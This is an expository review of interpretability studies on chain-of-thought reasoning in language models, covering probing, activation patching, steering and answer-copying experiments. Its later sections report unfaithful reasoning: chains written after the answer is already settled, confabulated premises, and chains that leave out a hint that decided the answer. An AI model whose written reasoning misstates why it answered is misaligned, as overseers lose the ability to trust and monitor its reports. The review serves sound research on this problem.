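For a new graph, a written path helps only if the network can work out each step with little computation from the prompt and the steps already written. In a star graph, the reversed path meets this condition, but the path from start to goal fails it at the first step. The obvious remedy is to write out the search before the path.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses this format for trees. In the example, the network would write H, E, C, A and then, in reverse, C, E, H. It gets the first four nodes from the edge list. It gets each later node from the text it has just written, by finding where the current node first appeared and taking the node before it. The network has to recognise A as the turning point, because the first C is followed by A and the second by E. The paper proves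 that shallow transformers can learn such tasks by writing a longer text instead of using more layers.

Working back from the goal is harder when nodes can have several parents. Saparov and colleagues therefore trained networks to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then returns to the last untried one. For the goal H, the trace could be A, B, D, G, C, E, H. Networks with three layers could learn the task at every graph size tested, which agrees with the theory that written steps can replace layers. But they still struggled more as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed more computation overall.

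They also tried splitting each step in two, so that the network first selected a visited node with an unvisited child and then named the child. Four-layer networks had the same trouble with larger graphs, and making them wider didn't help.

The written search most likely remained hard to learn because each step still depends on many tokens, though Saparov and colleagues don't establish the reason. After G, the network has to compare the visited nodes with the edge list to find that A has an untried child. Neither format records which nodes still have untried children, so the network has to work this out again whenever it needs to go back. Copying an updated list of these nodes into every step, as Turing programs copy the state of their tape, would probably make each step easier to learn, but the text would be much longer.

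## Does the model copy a written result or compute it again?

In the short sum from Kudo and colleagues' experiments, a model that has written "B = 5" and reached "A = 1 +" may copy the written 5, add 2 and 3 again, or use a sum cached since it read the question. By then, the text contains "B = 2 + 3" twice, once in the question and once in the chain of thought.

Activation patching can help to tell these routes apart. The table shows which value of B the model should use after a patch at one place from a similar problem in which B is 8:

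| Where the model gets B | Patch at the question's "B = 2 + 3" | Patch at the chain's "B = 2 + 3" | Patch at the chain's "B = 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the written digit | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Adds 2 and 3 again | 8 if it fetches the numbers here | 8 if it fetches the numbers here | 5 |
| Uses a value held since the question | 8 | 5 | 5 |

### When the value first becomes readable

Kudo and colleagues tested nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Yi and Mistral families. Each prompt contained three solved examples showing how to lay out the chain. On problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", every model wrote the whole chain correctly at least 93% of the time.

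Before patching anything, they used linear probes to find out when each value appears. They counted a value as present once a probe at some layer read it correctly in more than 90% of test problems. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer and position in the question, and then in the chain, for five of the models:

| Model | B, in the question | B, in the chain | A, in the question | A, in the chain |
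|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 100% | 17.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.4% | 100% | 17.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 100% | 26.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.2% | 95.4% | 17.8% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 28.9% | 100% | 17.8% | 100% |

In all nine models, probe accuracy for both values passed 90% only during the chain of thought. The probes for A were probably no better than guessing while the model read the question. Five of the nine models have the same score, 17.8%, which a probe would get by always predicting the most common answer.

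The linear probe's accuracy for the value of B first passed 90% inside the equation "B = 5", after the models had copied out "B = 2 + 3" and shortly before they wrote the digit. So the models don't seem to finish the addition as soon as they read the 3, at least not in a form that a linear probe can reliably find.

When the question stated "B = 2", a probe found the value there every time. When it included an equation that the answer didn't need, such as "C = 4 + 5", no probe on Qwen2.5-7B read C in more than 44% of problems, before or during the chain. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the solved examples that it can ignore C.

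### Where the next step gets the value

Kudo and colleagues then patched activations in Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems. In one example, the model solves "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3" using replacement activations from "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4". Each patch replaced the activations of one equation in four layers, and the model was given the correct text up to the token being tested. A patch succeeded if the model then wrote the other problem's number.

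When the model was about to write the digit in "B = 5", patching "B = 2 + 3" in the chain changed that digit, but patching the same equation in the question had almost no effect. When it was about to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", patching "B = 5" changed the digit, but patching either copy of "B = 2 + 3" did little. Each step therefore depended on the most recent place in the text that contained the information it needed. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model probably relies on the stored result and doesn't recompute it.

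The successful patch is better evidence for this than the failed ones. Each failed patch left the other copy of "B = 2 + 3" intact, so a model that drew on both copies might have kept its answer. The successful patch replaced only the activations at "B = 5", which should not have changed the result if the model had been adding 2 and 3 again. It doesn't show what the heads fetched from that equation, though, because it replaced everything in the residual stream there, including the written digit and whatever the upper layers had computed around it.

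The pattern was clearest in the Qwen models, apart from the one specialised in mathematics. In the other families, the question still had a weak influence on the digit in "B = 5". Those models may have read 2 and 3 partly from the question, or they may have stored a partial result there. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Writing a value can also fail by itself. When Llama-3.2-3B got B wrong, the probes had often found the correct value at an earlier token. In one case B was 4, but the model wrote 0. Kudo and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the model may represent computed digits and digits from the question similarly and confuse them.

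They also point out that their problems require step-by-step work. Qwen2.5-7B got only 77.8% of them right without a chain of thought. On questions that a model can answer from general knowledge, the answer may already be readable before the chain begins.

### How much the probes can show

In the preprint *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, independent researcher Shalev Merin (2026) challenges the half of this argument that relies on probing. A probe can miss something that is present, and it can succeed when the model has computed nothing.

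Shalev Merin showed that a probe can miss information that is present in a model's activations, by testing whether a digit from a word problem could still be found at the last token of the prompt. A standard probe, trained on 77 different questions, read the digit only 12% to 27% of the time in four small models, where guessing gives 10%. With 45,000 training questions, the best figure was 52%. To isolate the digit's effect, Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted the copies' average activations from the activations of each copy. A probe trained on these differences read the digit 79% to 97% of the time, depending on the model.

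This weakens any argument based on a failed probe, though it applies less to Kudo and colleagues than to studies of ordinary word problems. The standard probe failed because each question's wording changed the activations much more than the digit did, and Kudo and colleagues' problems differ only in their numbers, letters and signs. On similarly uniform prompts, such as "What is 247 plus 580?", Shalev Merin's standard probe read both numbers at least 96% of the time.

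The second problem is more serious for the 50.5% that the probes reached for B before the chain. Suppose the activations at some position contain only separate copies of the two numbers, a and b. A linear probe can learn to give each candidate answer s the score 2sa + 2sb − s². For 2 and 3, the scores are 24 for s = 4, 25 for s = 5 and 24 for s = 6, so the probe picks the right sum even though the model hasn't added the numbers. Kudo and colleagues' problems also include subtractions, which make this harder, but a probe that always picked the sum would still be right on all the additions.

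Shalev Merin therefore compared the probes with others given only the separate digits. On the same kind of problem in Qwen2.5-7B, the probes given the model's activations did better, by 38 percentage points at the end of B's equation in the question and by 14 at the last token of the prompt. So the model had combined the numbers in some way. But a network mixes its inputs in many ways unrelated to the task, and a probe can partly read both 2 + 3 and 2 − 3 from such a mixture.

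Shalev Merin used pairs of problems that differed only in the sign to test whether the model had computed the result. If it had, the sum should leave a stronger mark on the activations in addition problems, and the difference should leave a stronger mark in subtraction problems. Instead, the difference left the stronger mark in both. This test can't show that the value is absent, though, because the same pattern appeared three tokens before the model wrote B, when it was about to give the right value.

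### Is the sum held from the question?

Patching gives a clearer answer. In a small check on 40 pairs of problems in Kudo and colleagues' format, Shalev Merin replaced the model's entire state at the end of B's equation in the question, and separately at the last token of the prompt. Neither replacement changed the value of B that the model later wrote when made at layer 12 or above. Kudo and colleagues also found almost no effect from patching the same equation.

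In a shorter format, the model writes only "b = 5, a = 6" without repeating the equation, so it has to get its numbers from the question. Replacing the activations at the last token of b's equation, which is the second number in the sum, changed the written b in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the part of the activations that encodes this number was just as effective. Replacing the part that encodes the sum, with the copied number removed from it, worked in only 2% of pairs. The model seems to have fetched the number and done the addition while it was writing.

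In the same format, the model also uses what it has written. When Shalev Merin replaced the part of the activations that encodes b at the written digit, the model's value for a changed accordingly in 81% of pairs. Replacing a random part of the same size had no effect.

Shalev Merin still doesn't conclude that the model holds no sum before a chain starts. The check used only 40 pairs and was not preregistered, and the 2% was slightly above the rate for a random replacement. The more specific tests were inconclusive.

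The evidence is stronger when the model answers without a chain, because it has to get from the question to the answer within a few tokens. Take two problems with the answer 6, one with 1 + 5 and the other with 2 + 4, where the second number is the value of b. Suppose the model works out b and carries it along the tokens between b's equation and the answer. If an experimenter replaces the first problem's states at those tokens with the second problem's, the model should compute 1 + 4 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems.

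Shalev Merin did this for all five tokens in between, at every layer, using problems that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. The model gave the predicted answer in 0.3% of 1,000 pairs that differed in the first number of b's equation and 0.2% of 1,000 that differed in the second. Replacing the state at the number itself produced the predicted answer in 90% and 88% of pairs. The numbers in the equation affected the answer until about layer 23 of 28. So the model used the original numbers to compute the answer in its late layers, rather than carrying a finished value of b forward.

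In a second version, the two problems had different answers but the same number to add to b. Moving the five states gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, mostly because of the state at the "=" just before the answer. This result is uncertain because Shalev Merin had decided in advance that 10% would count as a clear effect. The state at the "=" may contain a partly formed answer or copies of the numbers.

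An ordinary probe could read b at the last token of the question in up to 58% of problems, although the answer didn't depend on the state there. Shalev Merin found the same mismatch in questions such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The country was readable at the last token at least 92% of the time from layer 12 upwards, but replacing the state there had no effect up to layer 20. Replacing the state at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in more than 80% of prompts.

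The re-test covers one of the nine models and one kind of problem with small numbers. Within those limits, its patching results support Kudo and colleagues' main conclusion, which the probes alone could not have established.

### Editing the numbers in a long calculation

Each chain in Kudo and colleagues' problems is a handful of equations. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) used longer chains in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on two tasks. In long multiplication, the model writes a digit and a carry for every pair of digits. In the second task, the model must find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest total, moving only right or down. For each cell, it writes the best total so far, which is the cell's own number plus the larger of the totals to its left and above it. For a cell containing 61, with neighboring totals of 56 and 20,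 the model writes 117.

Zhu and colleagues then changed one number in a finished chain, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one multiplication, 8493 × 7, the model had multiplied 3 by 7 and written "digit 1, carry 2". They changed the carry to 4. The next step is 9 × 7 plus the carry, which now gives 67 instead of 65, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451. If it had recomputed the carry from 3 × 7, it would have got the original result.

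On four-digit multiplications, the final answer was exactly what the edited number implied in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74%. The success rate was considerably higher on the grids. The multiplication failures fall into these groups:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model took a shortcut past the written digits | 1,291 |
| It added the partial products incorrectly | 767 |
| The partial product didn't match the written digits | 496 |
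| It copied a partial product incorrectly into the final addition | 6 |
| Other | 56 |

Copying almost never failed. The shortcuts are more revealing because the model used something other than what it had written. They occurred mostly when one of the digits was 0 or 1. In 7967 × 1000, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9. The model used the 9 to write the next digit but still gave the product as 7967000. It had probably learned that multiplying by 1 means copying the number from the question, so it didn't need the digits it had just written. The model thus used both the chain and the question in the same calculation, and seems to have reached its final answer by the easier route.

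The name "variable" therefore fits most of the numbers in these chains, but not all of them. The model was also trained on correct chains, like the networks that Zhang and colleagues first trained on sequences of correct states, so little in its training would have taught it to check what it read. Models that have learned to check their work may respond differently to a planted error.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how much the model needs the text around the numbers. They removed words such as "digit" and "carry", so that "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" became "3*8 4 2". Models trained on the shorter chains did about as well as those trained on the full ones, and sometimes better.

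They then replaced the written numbers with single vectors. The vector for "digit 4, carry 2" has 20 entries, ten for each digit, and all are 0 except the two that mark the 4 and the 2. The model predicts this vector at one position and receives it as input at the next, just as it would receive a token. Accuracy on multiplication barely changed. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on grids with four rows and five columns, where the numbers are larger.

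When Zhu and colleagues packed two neighbouring cells of a grid into one vector, the model failed almost completely on totals with more than two digits. Each vector then required up to three rounds of comparing and adding, which the network had to finish before it could output the result. The next value became readable only from about layer 20 of 28, which left few layers for more steps. So the model can use an intermediate result in many forms, but it must be able to compute each result from the previous one in a single pass. Because they trained a separate model for each format, the experiments show what a model can learn to reuse, but they don't show that an ordinary model ignores the words between its numbers.

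### Copying the last number

At the end of a chain, a model usually has nothing left to compute, because its last step already contains the answer. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied this moment in three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems in words. Liu took chains from problems that each model had solved, edited them, supplied them as forced prefixes and had the model give its final answer. The sets of problems differ slightly between the rows of this table:

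| Chain supplied | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Correct answer kept, other numbers changed | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Correct steps, answer replaced by a wrong number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Cut off, with a neutral closing sentence added | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
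| No chain | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

(Gemma did badly even with a correct chain, because it handled supplied text poorly.)

The second row shows that the earlier numbers hardly mattered once the correct answer was in the text. The model may still have needed the earlier steps to reach the answer when it originally wrote the chain, but Liu makes no claim about that stage.

In the next two rows, the models saw the same correct steps, followed either by a wrong number or by no number. With the wrong number, they were almost always wrong, and Qwen and Llama gave that number more than 90% of the time. With no number to copy, Qwen got 40% right. In about three quarters of the recovered problems, a single operation on the last visible number was enough to reach the answer. The small models could sometimes do this last step, but they didn't do it when there was a number to copy. Liu leaves open whether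 copying suppresses the computation or just happens first.

Qwen and Llama usually copied the last number, even when the correct answer was still in the text. When Liu added a sentence with a wrong number after the final step, they gave that number 87% to 95% of the time. Gemma gave it only 12% to 19% of the time on the 196 problems where it could use a supplied chain properly. But when Liu replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, Gemma gave the wrong number in 57% of cases. Gemma seems to prefer a number that fits the rest of the chain, if there is one.

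What the models copied also depended on the words around the number:

| Text around the wrong number X | Qwen copies X | Llama copies X |
|---|---|---|
| "the answer is X" | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "actually it should be X" | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| X alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: X" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

So the models take a number near the end that the text presents as an answer, not simply the nearest number. In another test, the added number was a subtotal from an earlier step. Qwen copied it 86% of the time, but Llama copied it only 25% of the time and usually gave the correct answer instead.

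Liu also let the models write freely, and their final answers matched the last number in the chain 96% to 97% of the time. Wrong answers still matched 90.5% to 95.7% of the time. Liu takes this as further evidence for copying. It's weaker evidence than the results from the edited chains, because a model that made a mistake in its last calculation and then repeated the result would show the same match.

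To find the heads responsible, Liu ranked them by how much attention they paid to the correct answer in the chain. In Llama, setting the outputs of the top five heads to zero reduced accuracy from 99% to 79%, while removing random sets of five had no effect. None of the 21 failures was a straight copy of a number in the text, and in 14 of them the model gave two or three times the correct answer. Without these heads, Llama seems to have gone back to calculating and made mistakes. In Qwen, removing the top five heads had no effect, and accuracy collapsed only after Liu removed about 15, which means that many heads can do the copying. The effects were generally smaller when Liu replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, and one head in Gemma that had seemed to contribute 19 percentage points of accuracy contributed less than one. The findings about specific heads are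 therefore much less certain than the findings about the models' behaviour.

Larger models were harder to mislead. Qwen2.5-7B answered with the wrong last number in 9.5% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in about 5% to 32%, depending on how the number was chosen. Both still depended heavily on having the correct answer somewhere in the chain. But in Llama-3.1-8B, correct earlier steps added 20 percentage points to accuracy, compared with almost nothing in the 1B model. A 1.5B model trained to imitate the long chains of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 copied a wrong last number 71% of the time, less often than the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Liu describes the trend with size as preliminary because only two of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

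### When the text gives a value more than once

When reasoning, a model often states a result and then repeats it in the next sentence. In an addition, for example, it might write "the tens make 12, so write 2 and carry 1", and then "the hundreds are 2 + 4 + 1". *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied such carries in Olmo-3-7B, an open model. The model's developers published versions from each stage of its later training, which used example answers, then preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

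Dalton had the versions continue the same partly written chain with all attention to one chosen sentence blocked. Blocking the sentence that used the carry changed the digit in that column only slightly more often than blocking a random sentence did. When Dalton also blocked the sentence before it, where the model had worked out the carry, the final version got the digit wrong significantly more often than when two random sentences were blocked. The effect in the earliest version was too uncertain to interpret.

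The model used the written carry, but one of the two sentences was enough to supply it. If it had recomputed the carry from the question every time, blocking both sentences should have done no more harm than blocking two random ones. The test doesn't completely isolate the carry, because blocking both sentences also disturbed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing.

Attempts to change the carry inside the network were much less successful. Linear probes could read carries from the activations, with similar accuracy in the earliest and final versions. Dalton then tried to switch a carry between 0 and 1 in 64 pairs of problems. A method that learns which part of the activations to replace gave exactly the expected answer in 12.5% of cases in the final version and 1.6% in the earliest. Directly patching the eight tokens before the column's calculation never gave the expected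 answer. Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread over several places, or that the tests targeted the wrong one.

The versions also differed in how useful their chains were. Dalton gave each version the chains written by the others and asked for the final answer. Accuracy depended mainly on which version had written the chain, and all three did best with chains from the final version. Reinforcement learning may therefore have improved the chains the model writes more than how it reads them, although the versions also differ in their training data.

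## When has the model settled on its answer before it starts to reason?

Kudo and colleagues found that no probe could reliably read the final answer to their arithmetic problems before the chain of thought began. Other questions need hardly any calculation. To judge whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible, a model mainly has to know that Mbappe is a footballer and that the phrase comes from football. It could combine these facts while it processes the question, then write a chain of thought that leads to an answer it already has.

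In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after its conclusion is already guaranteed. In the LessWrong post *Post-hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, Cox (2025) adds the condition that the early answer must also influence the final one. Cox gives the example of an excellent mathematics student who knows the answer to an exam problem on sight, but still writes out the derivation and gives the result it leads to, without using the early answer.

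It therefore helps to keep three claims apart, because each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The answer is readable before the chain | A probe on activations from before the chain predicts the final answer |
| The early answer causes the final answer | Changing only those activations changes the final answer |
| The early answer shapes the chain | Changing only those activations changes what the chain says |

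### Reading the answer at the end of the question

Cox trained probes on one model, Gemma-2 9B. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) extended the work to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from clues about the order of three objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

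Each prompt contained four solved examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe used the residual stream at that last colon. Cox and colleagues averaged the activations of 500 training questions, separately for those the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between its activations and w. The measure of success is the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range across the five models, next to their average accuracy with and without a chain:

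| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy, without → with chain |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78% → 80% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 86% → 86% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 72% → 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 69% → 78% |

The probes did best on the two tasks where the chain hardly improved accuracy, and worst on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues conclude that on logical deduction the models work out the answer while writing. That is plausible, but the probes' performance doesn't closely track how much the chain helps. The chain helped almost as much on sports questions as on logical deduction, yet the probes still did well there. And the smallest Gemma model had the lowest AUC on logical deduction, 0.69, although the chain didn't improve its accuracy there. Its answers may instead have been hard to predict because the models sampled their text with some randomness.

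A high AUC also doesn't show what the probe detects. The models were usually right, so a probe that detects any feature correlated with the correct answer will also predict their answers. Cox and colleagues passed the direction w through the output table to see which tokens it favours. For several models, these included "impossible" on anachronisms and "unacceptable" on social questions, among many meaningless fragments. They think the probes detect general concepts like these, which determine the answer in context, rather than a stored decision such as "my answer is A".

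*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* (2026) reports something similar for multiple-choice questions in three model families. In these models, a "correctness direction" at the delimiter after each option indicates whether the model treats that option as correct, so the model forms part of its judgement while it is still reading the question.

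### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes:

x′ = x + αw

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction, towards "yes" or "no". They took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed towards the wrong answer at the layer where the probe worked best. For comparison, they also pushed with random vectors at right angles to w and of the same length.

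Steering along w changed more than half of the answers, and it always worked better than a random push. But strong random pushes also changed up to about half of them. A model that is too disrupted to reason guesses, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. The comparison is clearest in the two largest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, because random pushes had much less effect on them.

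This experiment doesn't quite test whether the early answer causes the final one. Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token the model wrote, but not at the colon where the probe had found the answer. They acknowledge that the vector may have acted directly on the choice of the final answer token, and suggest that it no longer be added once the model nears that point. A more direct test would patch only the activations at the end of the question. A value that is readable there need not affect the answer, as Shalev Merin's results on questions about capital cities showed.

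Another approach, circuit tracing, follows how each set of activations influences the next through the network. Cox and colleagues cite a trace from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) in which a model derived its answer directly from the prompt and bypassed the intermediate reasoning. In the resulting graph, the model used its written steps to reach the answer if the strong paths into the answer start at those steps, rather than starting at the question and skipping them. If the question suggests an answer and paths run from that suggestion into the numbers in the chain, the model worked backwards from the suggestion. Each graph covers a single prompt, so it can't show how common each case is.

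### What the steered chains say

Cox's post sorts the steered chains by whether their premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| Some premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In one case of non-entailment, the model wrote that Frederik Andersen is a hockey player and that crossing the blue line is a hockey term, but concluded that a sentence combining the two was implausible. In one case of confabulation, it wrote that a bicycle kick is a common goal in basketball and concluded that a basketball player could plausibly score one. Non-entailment suggests that the push affected the answer without going through the text. In confabulation, the push changed the text, and the answer followed from it.

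Of 69 chains on sports questions from the strongest steering in Cox's post, GPT-4 classified 34 as non-entailment and 31 as confabulation. Cox argues that steering did not simply corrupt the model's knowledge of sport, because making an implausible sentence plausible takes a false premise that fits the particular athlete and action, and random damage would rarely produce one. Cox concludes that the model probably plans its reasoning to support a predetermined answer.

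All three examples of confabulation in the post contain the same false premise, that the action is "common" in the athlete's sport. A push towards "plausible" at every token could explain this more simply, by making "common" more likely when the model reaches that word, without any plan for the conclusion. To separate the two explanations, one would have to push only before the chain starts and check whether the false premises still appear.

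The later paper found a messier pattern. In a random sample of 200 steered chains from all models, tasks and strengths, GPT-5-mini classified 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 5 as sound. On a second pass, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Hallucination became more common with stronger steering, so many of these chains probably reflect damage to the model more than the influence of an early answer.

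### How confidence moves along the chain

Researchers can also follow a possible early answer through the chain without changing any activations. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, cut each chain after every step and asked the model for its answer at that point. Their confidence score is

cᵢ = P(A | question, r₁, …, rᵢ)

where A is the answer the model gave after the full chain and r₁ to rᵢ are the steps so far. The score c₀ is the probability of that answer before any reasoning. If the model has settled early, the scores should stay flat.

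They used multiple-choice questions on common sense, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science, mostly from sets where earlier work had found that chains help little. The table shows how often the answer after the chain differed from the answer before it:

| Type of model | Models | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, Llama-8B | 25% |
| Trained to reason by reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | 24% |
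| Distilled, i.e. trained on the chains of DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 32B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65% |

The instruction-tuned models' confidence stayed mostly flat, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-32B behaved similarly. QwQ-32B's confidence changed more, even when its answer stayed the same. The models trained by reinforcement learning changed their answers about as rarely as the instruction-tuned ones, but the changes more often led to the correct answer.

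Distilled models started out much less certain, and their confidence usually rose sharply near the end of the chain, often at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the model needed the whole chain to reach its answer. But chains also tend to state their conclusion in the last step, and Liu's experiments showed that small models readily copy a stated answer. So the jump may mark where the answer appears in the text, while the work that led to it came earlier. Distilled models may also give poor answers when cut off at the start because they were rarely trained to answer without a chain, which would inflate the 65%.

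### Early answers in large reasoning models

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence in a study of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points along each chain, the researchers predicted the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, made the model answer at once, and had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and name any answer the text had reached.

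Linear probes on a single token did little better than guessing, because no one token reliably holds the answer at an arbitrary point in a long chain. Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each earlier token when averaging their activations. They trained these probes on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects that mostly test recall.

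On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the chain, long before Gemini could tell from the text which answer the model would give. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose along the chain. A difference of zero means that the text reveals the answer as fast as the probe picks it up:

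| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is nearly complete for DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-OSS 120B still had a sizeable gap on the hard questions. Part of each gap may come from the instructions to Gemini, which allowed it to decline to name an answer until the text pointed to one and so presumably kept its early accuracy low.

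Model size matters in the same way as question difficulty. On MMLU, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the chain, while the probe for the full model was accurate almost at once. A small model may need to reason through questions that a large model can answer from memory.

Boppana and colleagues also stopped the model as soon as the probes predicted its answer with high confidence. This cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy, so on easy questions much of the text had little effect on the result.

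Cox and colleagues tried their method on a smaller reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes at the end of the question did considerably worse than in the instruction-tuned models, except on anachronisms, where the AUC exceeded 0.9. Even there, steering barely changed the answers. Their explanation is that a model trained to reason relies more on the tokens it writes than on the answer it leaned toward beforehand. The steering method may also work poorly on this model.

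### Steps written after the answer has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked at the same delay step by step in nine open models on seven sets of problems. They passed the activations at each step through the model's output table to get the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by that step. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

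When they disagreed, the probability most often hardly changed while the model went on writing (58.0% of 168,302 cases). Li, Yang and colleagues call these confabulated steps. The term refers only to timing, so these steps, unlike the confabulations in Cox's experiments, need not contain false premises.

Both measures are crude. The first tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one counts as undecided. The second counts an answer as reached even when the text only mentions it as a possibility. Agreement also varied between problem sets, from 91% for Llama-3.1-8B on the logic puzzles of PrOntoQA to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, which involves planning a path through a graph.

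If confabulated steps don't contribute to the answer, cutting the chain at one should barely reduce accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues cut chains at the confabulated step where the probability of the correct answer was highest, then had the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The comparison with random steps favors their method, since a random cut often comes before the model has reached the answer. The gain over nearby cuts came from tasks with simple answers, such as logical deduction (8.0 points). There was no such gain on mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, where the model may still have been computing.

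Another of their predictions failed. At some steps, the probability of the correct answer jumped before the text stated it. They labelled these steps hidden reasoning and expected that removing them would change the answer, so cutting there should have reduced accuracy. Instead, accuracy after these cuts was 4.6 points higher than after a cut at a nearby step and 16.1 points higher than after a random cut.

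Their revised explanation is that the jump marks the point where the model finishes working out the answer, so the reasoning after it is no longer needed. To check this, they moved the cut from just before the jump to just after it. In the 73 chains where both cuts were possible, cutting before the jump made no clear difference compared with nearby cuts, while cutting after it raised accuracy by 13.7 points. This fits the revised explanation, but they proposed that explanation after seeing the first result, and 73 chains is a small sample.

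Another of their findings is hard to reconcile with the model settling on its answer early. Across 35 combinations of model and problem set, chains improved accuracy most where the two measures agreed least (a correlation of −0.42). If the model had already settled on its answer, leaving out the chain should have reduced accuracy only slightly. ProsQA accounts for much of the correlation, so it may reflect that task more than chains in general. Still, a probability above 0.3 may often mean that the model leans toward an answer but needs the chain to confirm it.

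### Early answers that the chain can still change

A model's early answer can be easy to read with a probe and still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced correct reasoning chains with slightly edited ones that implied the opposite answer, the models changed their answers 52% to 78% of the time on anachronisms, but only 10% to 38% of the time on social questions. The probes were almost perfect on both tasks, so they showed which answer the model was leaning towards but not how easily the text could change it.

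Keeping an early answer can also be useful. Cox and colleagues point out that if a model is confident from the start and then makes a mistake in its chain, it may do better to return to its first answer than to follow the mistake. Keeping the first answer does harm only when that answer is wrong. Some chains do revise the early answer. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in chains where the probes also showed large changes, though they couldn't consistently match the two to the same moment.

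Whether the chain of thought leaves out a cause of the answer is a separate question from whether the model settled on the answer early. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested for such omissions by adding hints to their questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, or a tag that names one option as the answer. When the model switched to the hinted option, they used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the chain gave the hint as a reason.

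If the hint had decided the answer before the chain began, confidence in the hinted option should have been high from the start. In two of the distilled models, it often rose during the chain instead, even when the chain never mentioned using the hint. Those chains left out the reason for the answer but helped produce it. In the reasoning-trained models, confidence in the hinted option was high from the start and stayed there, including in chains by QwQ-32B that acknowledged the hint. Those chains correctly reported the reason for the answer, but the model had settled on the answer before writing them.

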